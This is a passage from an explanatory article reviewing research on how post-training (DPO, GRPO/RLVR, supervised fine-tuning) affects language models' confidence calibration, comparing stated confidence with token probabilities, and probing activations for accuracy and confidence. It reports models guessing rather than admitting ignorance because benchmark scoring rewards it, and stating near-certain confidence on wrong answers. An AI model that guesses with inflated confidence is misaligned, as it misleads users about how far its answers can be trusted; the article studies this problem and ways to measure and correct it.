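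The researchers also tried a fix that caps βm in the loss. The cap is lower for prompts on which the frozen copy was uncertain. While βm is above the cap, the slope is zero, so the pair has no effect on training. This version made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, 35% fewer than standard DPO, and kept its accuracy. The cap slowed the damage to calibration, but ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over ten passes.

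### Training on checked answers

RLVR doesn't use raters. In its most common form, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model ended up almost equally confident in everything it wrote. To measure overconfidence alone, they used a version of ECE that includes only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though accuracy was improving, which by itself would have narrowed the gap between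 confidence and accuracy.

Ma and colleagues' explanation starts from the objective, which is to maximise the expected reward. For a given problem, this is the total probability of all the right responses, so it is highest when wrong responses have a probability of zero. Any division of probability among several right responses earns the same reward, so their claim that the best solution must put all probability on a single response is too strong. But probability kept on an alternative answer earns nothing. Concentrating probability on one answer does no harm on the training problems, where that answer is right, but on a slightly different problem the probabilities may stay close to 1 while the answer becomes wrong.

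### The incentive to guess

A model can't know everything in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on the error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual way of grading discourages this.

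Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model whose best answer has a probability p of being right expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

points for answering and 0 for declining. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance beats an admission of ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank the admission below an answer with invented facts.

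A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)c. This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To place the dividing line at a chosen confidence t, the test needs a penalty of

c = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. The paper mistakenly lists 2 points for t = 0.75. A model with a confidence of 0.6 in the answer 1912 should give it when the penalty is 1, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. When the penalty is 3, its expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should decline to answer.

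Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. A single model could then be optimal at every threshold by answering whenever its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. If the penalty for wrong answers were hidden, developers would have to guess how cautious to make the model. They also argue that extra tests for hallucination won't help much while the main leaderboards keep the old scoring, because a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that expresses uncertainty.

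The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly any developer responds to it. In RLVR, though, the incentive is part of the training, because the standard reward is the same for an error and an admission of ignorance.

### A reward for accurate confidence

An error penalty teaches a model when to decline, but the reader of an answer still doesn't learn whether its confidence was 0.76 or 0.99. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to

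c − (q − c)²,

where c is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward. The second is the Brier score, subtracted as a penalty. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

Suppose again that the answer has a probability p of being right. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

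p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².

Its derivative with respect to q is 2p − 2q, so the maximum is at q = p, where the stated confidence equals the true probability. For p = 0.6, a stated confidence of 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while 0.9 scores 0.27 and 1.0 scores 0.20.

At q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with the chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. With the Brier penalty alone, it could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer, such as 1650 for the bridge, with a confidence of 0. Under the combined reward, that response earns 0, while answering 1912 with honest confidence earns 0.36 on average.

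Some measures of calibration lack this property. If the reward used the logarithmic score instead, it would subtract −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Answering 1912 with an honest confidence of 0.6 would then receive 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities has the property if its penalties are bounded, unlike those of the logarithmic score, and the reward for a right answer is large enough.

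The base model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. In this version, two thirds of the questions were missing one or both paragraphs. The last two columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
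|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, its Brier score was also 0.37, and its AUROC was at chance level. Stating 100% confidence on every question would produce exactly these scores. The RLVR model's ECE was still better than the base model's on HotpotQA, but only because it was right more often. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, RLVR made calibration worse.

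RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 percentage points. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and had an ECE of 0.10, against 0.26 for RLVR. RLCR models also write a short analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. To test whether this analysis caused the better calibration, Damani and colleagues prompted the RLVR model to write one too, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

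An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high. The RLCR model's stated confidences on those datasets could also be inconsistent with each other. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence stated for each distinct answer, the total often exceeded 1.

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. On five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, RLCR scored 4.3 points below their method, which matched plain GRPO. They argue that in an overconfident model, a training step that lowers confidence also tends to make right responses less likely, if confidence and correctness are positively correlated. This is compatible with the derivation above, which identifies the best possible end state but doesn't show that training will reach it efficiently. Their method applies the reward for correctness only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and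 the reward for calibration only to the tokens that state the confidence. It lowered the average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state their confidence twice, before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves problems like this one, so the training target is the share of right answers among its sampled responses. After reasoning, it can judge a specific answer, so the target is whether that answer is right. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the ECE on mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single confidence, and accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best.

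### Whether rescaling would be enough

If post-training only stretched the model's confidence scale, so that an old 0.7 became a new 0.95, rescaling would correct it, as it did for the early RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. Rescaling can't help once confidence no longer tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

After post-training, agreement between repeated samples mostly stopped distinguishing correct answers from errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and used the entropy of the distinct answers to detect errors. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. In 68.4% of the post-trained models' confident errors, the new samples repeated the same false name. The temperature contributed to this repetition, and at 1.0 the figure for Mistral-7B was 44.1%.

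Token probabilities kept more of the ranking than agreement between samples did. Among answers with a sequence confidence of at least 0.95, agreement had an AUROC of 0.54 for the post-trained Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, while sequence confidence reached 0.66 and 0.72. The small differences between 0.95 and 1 still carried some information, but its practical value was limited. Discarding the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

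In several Mistral-7B models, the activations held more information about which answers were right than the outputs did. Huang and colleagues trained probes on these activations to separate 2,000 right answers from 2,000 wrong ones, all given with high confidence. In two middle layers, the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 and 0.78 for the starting model, and 0.77 and 0.79 after ten passes of DPO. With the ceiling on the DPO loss, they reached 0.78 and 0.81. DPO had made the model's outputs much more confident, but a probe could still detect many of the errors. The experiment didn't use the Tülu 3 models, so it doesn't show how much of this information their activations kept.

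Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking directly for RLVR in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and used perplexity, which is 1 divided by the sequence confidence, to rank right and wrong responses to the same problem. As training went on, accuracy rose but the ranking got steadily worse.

Wang and colleagues trace the decline to the way GRPO adds up its rewards. Its training step is equivalent to one that increases the confidence gap between right and wrong responses, summed over all pairs. This sum can grow while the ranking gets worse. Two pairs with gaps of +1 and +1 are both in the right order and have a total of 2. Gaps of +5 and −1 have a total of 4, but one pair is in the wrong order. They replaced the sum with a function that increases only a little when an already large gap widens and more when a reversed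 gap is corrected. In their experiments, this improved the ranking by up to 15% over GRPO, with equal or higher accuracy.

### Training that restores calibration

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found in *Know When You're Wrong* that more training can undo much of the damage. They started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it on seven tasks, including trivia and school mathematics. For tasks with fixed options, they took confidence from the probabilities of the options. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. With the same data, GRPO left the ECE at 0.135 and the AUROC at 0.809, while DPO left them at 0.117 and 0.785.

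This seems to conflict with the Tülu 3 results, in which supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the confident errors, but the training data differed. Xie and colleagues included examples in which the model had to judge its own answers, so cross-entropy training could teach it how often those answers were right. For mathematics and trivia, they used the model's own correct solutions, because training on the original mathematics solutions had lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. The experiment shows that supervised training can restore calibration when a developer has suitable examples. Because they tested on the same seven tasks, it does not show whether the improvement would carry over to other questions.

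The restored confidence was more useful for controlling how often a system looked up documents. Xie and colleagues built a system that did so whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

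### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), uses 6,000 questions in six domains to measure whether models decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. At the launch, the firm criticized grading without penalties, as Kalai and colleagues do. All but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer to a hard question than a right one. The benchmark's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero. This is the 1-point penalty from the earlier calculation, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 0.5.

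The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly at its maximum setting.

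The two Gemini models are post-trained assistants, so post-training doesn't have to cause frequent guessing. The rates don't show how Google achieved this, and they measure only the decision to answer, not the token probabilities behind it. A low rate doesn't indicate broad knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the list after the two Gemini models, at 8%.

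## Confidence stated as a percentage compared with token probabilities

Post-training tends to push token probabilities too high and make repeated samples agree too often. One way to avoid both problems with little compute is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this stated confidence is better than token probabilities, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measured the two.

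### The 2023 result

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the openly available Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Their simplest prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Other prompts asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. They took this idea from psychology research, which found that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

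The researchers compared this with semantic confidence rather than token probabilities themselves, because many closed models didn't expose those. They estimated semantic confidence from only ten answers to each question. The table gives their results on SciQ. Selective accuracy is a system's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff, so higher is better.

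| Model | ECE, ten samples | ECE, stated with one guess | ECE, stated with four guesses | Selective accuracy, ten samples | Selective accuracy, stated with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
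| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

With four guesses, stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence estimated by sampling in all five models, and in four of them it cut the calibration error by more than half. With one guess, stated confidence was worse calibrated than sampling for both Claude models. A chain of thought before the answer didn't improve calibration.

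Only GPT-3.5 had higher selective accuracy with stated confidence, so the last two columns don't support the view that stated confidence is better, even though the paper became the standard reference for that view. Llama-2-70B-Chat's results were also mixed on the other datasets. With one guess, its stated confidence had the lower ECE on all three datasets, but its selective accuracy was lower than with token probabilities on TriviaQA (0.793 compared with 0.865) and higher on TruthfulQA (0.502 compared with 0.407).

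Selective accuracy is also hard to interpret here. Asking the model for four guesses can change its final answer, so a lower value may come from worse answers instead of a worse ranking. A fair comparison has to keep the answers the same.

### The same answers, measured differently

Kim and Kang met this condition in the experiment from the first section, where they changed only the text before each answer. They used the one-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues to get the answers and their stated confidence.

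Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Sequence confidence scored 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, so the better signal depended on the prompt. The better signal changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only cases where the confidence intervals excluded a tie.

An instruction that asked only for a short answer already raised the AUROC of the sequence confidence to 0.722, so the request for a probability wasn't the main cause of the increase. One likely reason is that without such an instruction, the model tends to answer in a full sentence, so a name on its own has a low probability even if the model is confident in the name.

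Calibration can also reverse for a simpler reason, which is that average sequence confidence rises from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the original prompt. If the model is right 60% of the time on a dataset, these averages miss its accuracy by 0.45 and 0.13, so the original prompt looks better. If it is right 30% of the time, they miss by 0.15 and 0.43, so the bare question looks better. The experiments followed this pattern. Sequence confidence was better calibrated with the original prompt in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the settings where it was below 50%.

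Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published studies, which used fifteen methods in total. Six methods took the probability signal from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five took it from a prompt that did. The descriptions of the other four didn't fully specify the prompt.

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of this problem because the prompt already asks for a single letter. When Kim and Kang switched to that format, it never changed which signal ranked answers better. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two signals in seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages and English. In the African languages, stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probability, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429. In English the two were about equally well calibrated. Stated confidence ranked answers less well in both English and the African languages.

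Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang inserted chosen answers into the model's reply and had the model generate only the probability. Stated confidence was 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer to the same question. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice that difference.

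### How much of the gap is scale

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four numbered options and took the probability of the number the model chose. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase covered a range of 0.1, and the researchers used the midpoint as the stated confidence.

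The paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. However, the token probabilities were first recalibrated on 1,000 other questions, but the stated confidence was not. The supplementary results include both measures with and without recalibration.

| Model | ECE, stated, raw | ECE, token, raw | ECE, stated, recalibrated | ECE, token, recalibrated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
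|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.388 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.290 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities in three of the four models when both signals are raw, as it mostly was in 2023, and in all four when both are recalibrated. (The paper's text gives the recalibrated range for stated confidence as 0.005 to 0.032, which omits the 0.001 for GPT-4o.) The reported calibration advantage of token probabilities therefore comes entirely from recalibrating only one of the two signals.

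Kumaran and colleagues corrected the token probabilities by dividing the logits by a single temperature, and the stated confidence by isotonic regression. The temperature was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Gemma, whereas the early RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues tested needed only 2.5. Isotonic regression fits a value to each confidence phrase, with the constraint that a stronger phrase never gets a lower value than a weaker one. If answers rated "Almost certain" are right 65% of the time, the method replaces that phrase's original value of 0.95 with 0.65.

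This makes a low ECE easy to reach. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions. If it had called every answer "Almost certain", recalibration would have produced the useless constant confidence from the first section, with an ECE near 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its actual ECE of 0.001 and AUROC of 0.546 are close to those values. Recalibration corrected the scale of the stated confidence, but its ranking of the answers remained weak, and token probabilities ranked them better in all four models. Elsewhere the paper gives higher AUROCs for the token probabilities, 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for Gemma, which would make their lead larger.

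### Which signal predicts that a model will decline

Kumaran and colleagues then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

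To see what predicted these decisions, the researchers fitted a statistical model using confidence from the first round, before abstaining was possible. The model also included question difficulty, how easily Wikipedia searches found relevant text, and features of the question's wording. The table shows how well each set of predictors fitted the decisions, measured by a pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than assuming one constant rate of abstention.

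| Model | Other factors only | With token probability | With stated confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence and token probability each improved the prediction of abstention when added to the other. For GPT-4o, stated confidence added 0.061 and token probability added 0.067. For Gemma, stated confidence was the better single predictor of abstention, even though its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was barely above chance.

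So a model's stated confidence can help predict what it will do even when it barely predicts whether the model is right. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as self-evaluation that is partly separate from the probabilities of the answers. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that some questions make a model cautious for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and this caution both lowers its stated confidence and leads it to abstain.

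An intervention on Gemma gave stronger evidence that confidence causes the decision. The researchers took the average difference in activations between high- and low-confidence questions and added or subtracted it while the model responded to new ones. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers had sorted the questions by token probabilities, so this experiment doesn't show that stated confidence has a causal role of its own.

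### Why so many answers get 95%

Much of the information about a model's confidence is lost when the model picks a number to express it. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different values, and it gave 95 for more than half of the sentences.

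Larger and newer models do this too. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common confidence ratings made up between 78% and 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68.4% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 gave 42.1% of its answers a rating of 95, and 85% of those were right.

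A model writes "95" as a token or several tokens, each with its own probabilities. If the tokens are single digits, one can average over the digits that the model might have written:

confidence = sum of 10d × P(tens digit = d) + sum of d × P(units digit = d), for d from 0 to 9

Suppose a model answers "1912" to a question about an invented bridge and "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and writes 95 as its percentage confidence both times. The probabilities it gives the possible tens digits differ between the two answers. The probabilities for the units digit are the same, 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0, which adds 4 points to the expected percentage in each case.

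| Answer | P(9) | P(8) | P(7) | Tens | Units | Average | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 85 | 4 | 89 | 95 |
| Paris | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 89.5 | 4 | 93.5 | 95 |

The written numbers are the same, but the average is higher for Paris than for 1912. The formula is an approximation because the probabilities of the units digit depend on which tens digit the model wrote. It also needs an adjustment for 100, which has three digits.

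On the film reviews, the averages made it easier to set a threshold. With the written numbers, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left an accuracy of 97.9%. To reach 98%, Merdjanovska and colleagues had to move to the next available value and reject 39.7%. With the averages, they reached 98% by rejecting only 28.1%.

Across four classification datasets, averaging raised selective accuracy from 0.713 to 0.736. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Most of the gain probably came from separating answers that had been tied, and the model was about as overconfident as before.

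The ties also affect the comparison with token probabilities. Eight distinct confidence values give only a few points on the curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Many researchers join these points with straight lines, which assumes that intermediate thresholds exist. This method gave stated confidence a selective accuracy of 0.758, compared with 0.723 for the probability of the label's tokens. With a stepped curve, which uses only the thresholds that exist, stated confidence fell to 0.713 and the token probability stayed at 0.723. As in the experiment by Kim and Kang, the better signal changed without any change in the model's output. Stated confidence still had the higher AUROC, at 0.661 compared with 0.623.

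The term "token probability" is also ambiguous. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for an average, computed from token probabilities, over the possible first decimals of the stated confidence. This average measures the model's stated confidence in its answer rather than the probability of the answer itself.

Changing the confidence scale can help without access to token probabilities. All seven models that Dai and Wang tested on different scales separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100, though the gains were modest. A scale of 60 to 100 made things worse because the ratings clustered even closer to the top. On an unusual scale of 3 to 38, more than half of the ratings were still multiples of five, and up to 21% fell clearly outside the permitted range.

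### Near-maximum confidence in small models

Coarse values can still rank answers if the model uses them selectively. On the 0 to 100 scale, the stated confidence of the six main models in Dai and Wang had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. Small models often give almost every answer the same value.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven post-trained models 524 trivia questions and told them to add a confidence from 0 to 100 to each answer. On average, the models stated 95 or more for 91.7% of their answers, ranging from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Stated confidence only weakly ranked correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.527 to 0.683), and this ranking came mainly from the few answers with lower ratings.

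Replacing the numbers with ten phrases made the results worse, with accuracy falling below 5% in five of the seven models. Kumaran and colleagues used the same phrases, but presented them after their models had answered. Cacioli put the rating task in the instructions for the question, which probably interfered with answering. All of these results come from one dataset and two prompts, with greedy decoding, so a different prompt might produce better results from the same models.

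In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that the entropy of Gemma 3 4B's first token distinguished correct from incorrect trivia answers better than the model's stated confidence did. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for first-token entropy on the same answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of such gaps and found stated confidence and accuracy along nearly perpendicular directions.

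In the same study, Cacioli tried to improve the stated confidence by fine-tuning. For each of 2,000 questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set a target confidence, from 5% if none was right to 95% if all were. The first attempt used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. The second used all 2,000 questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774, higher than that of token entropy.

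This improvement had drawbacks. The model now stated almost no confidence levels except 5% and 95%, and it was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and 77.1% of those it gave 95%. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The second attempt, which was not part of the registered plan, shows that even a small model can learn to flag many of its errors in words, but its stated confidence worked more as a warning than as a percentage. The calibration rewards in the previous section are meant to produce finer distinctions in confidence.

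### Choosing a signal for a purpose

Token probabilities are usually better than stated confidence for ranking answers, for example to decide which ones a person should check first, if the interface exposes them. They should come from the same prompt that produced the answer. Stated confidence is a reasonable substitute in large recent models but a poor one in the small models above.

A threshold needs more care because it depends on the level of the confidence as well as its order. Kim and Kang fitted a correction to sequence confidence under one prompt and applied it to the same answers under another. The Brier score rose from 0.196 to about 0.32 in one direction and from 0.170 to about 0.32 in the other, both worse than the 0.25 that stating 0.5 for every answer would have scored. Changing the prompt of a running system can therefore make its old threshold misleading, and developers have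 to fit a new one.

Telling a model to apply a confidence threshold is less reliable than using a program outside the model, which can apply it exactly. Kumaran and colleagues instructed models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained half the time at an instructed threshold of only about 46% when its recalibrated token probability was 80%. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%.

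Someone reading an answer has neither token probabilities nor a set of test questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users rely on what the model states and how it behaves. A stated percentage is easy to understand but usually too high. A developer can replace each stated value with the accuracy measured on similar questions, so that a reader sees 79% when Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 100. On questions like those in the test, about two thirds of the answers would then show the same 79%.

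## Reading accuracy and stated confidence from inside the network

Stated confidence is usually too high, and in small models it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. Either the network has no better information about its errors, or it has that information but doesn't use it when it writes the number. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar argue for the second explanation.

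### Probes and steering

At one token position in one layer, the activations of Qwen2.5-7B are a list of 3,584 numbers, h₁ to h₃₅₈₄. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the predictions come close to known values, such as the model's accuracy on each question. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the prediction depends only on how far the activations lie along that direction.

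A probe only reads the activations, while steering changes them by adding a multiple of some direction as the network runs. If the output then shifts as expected, the direction affects what the model writes.

To find a direction for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence using eleven versions of one prompt. Most versions included a note about how confident to be, and the most cautious note told the model to assume it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. They averaged these differences over all questions to get the direction.

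Adding this direction raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest downward steering in the main results, and 86% with the strongest upward steering. The effect was much weaker for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, where the same steering moved the average between 53% and 64%. A direction computed from mathematics problems also worked on trivia and general knowledge.

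Comparing ratings of the same question removes differences in topic and difficulty, but not the differences between the notes, which specified how high the model's ratings should be. The experiment therefore shows that the direction controls the number the model states, but not that the direction contains any estimate of whether the answer is right.

### The three prompts

Miao and Ungar looked for that estimate separately, using three prompts. In the first, they asked the model only for an answer. In the second, they told it not to solve the problem, but to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could. In the third, they asked for a rating and then a solution. For each prompt, they read the activations at the last token, before the model had written anything.

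Accuracy here is the share of correct answers among 50 sampled for each question. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a linear probe on activations from the answer-only prompt had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. On questions held out from training, the best such probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy. Probes for stated confidence, trained on activations from the rating-only prompt, explained up to 85% of the variation in the ratings. The directions found by the accuracy and stated-confidence probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer.

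Miao and Ungar also replaced the probes with differences between average activations. They subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence average to get one direction, and did the same for accuracy to get another. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. With the prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, which means that the activation differences associated with higher confidence and higher accuracy pointed in roughly opposite directions. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of getting it right.

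The two extremes come from different layers, 21 and 15, so the drop from +0.26 to −0.63 doesn't describe a change in any one layer. The change of sign is more robust, since the cosine was negative in all layers with the combined prompt. The explanation that written reasoning interferes is doubtful, because the combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from before the model had written either. The instruction to solve the problem may still have changed the activations.

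### What a cosine near zero means

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.017 (1/√3584). A cosine below 0.04 therefore means that the two probes' weights are little more alike than random weights would be.

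The two probes can give related predictions even when the cosine between their weights is 0. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, x and y, where x predicts accuracy and y predicts stated confidence. The probes would have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine would be 0. But if x and y had a correlation of 0.9 across questions, stated confidence would follow accuracy closely. The cosine depends only on the weights, while the correlation between the predictions also depends on how the activations vary from question to question.

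Part of the angle between the two probes could also come from the change of prompt, because the accuracy probe used activations from the answer-only prompt and the confidence probe used activations from the rating-only prompt.

In an appendix to the paper, Miao and Ungar addressed much of this by training both kinds of probe on matched activations and extracting ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 degrees for random sets. After they removed all the accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variation. Removing the confidence directions affected the accuracy probe more, leaving it with 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and never exceeded 0.40.

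The information about accuracy and the information about stated confidence are thus largely separate, with some overlap. The accuracy information also appears weaker in these tests than the correlation of 0.80 suggests, since the part of it that was independent of stated confidence explained only 17% to 28% of the variation in accuracy.

### A correction in two passes

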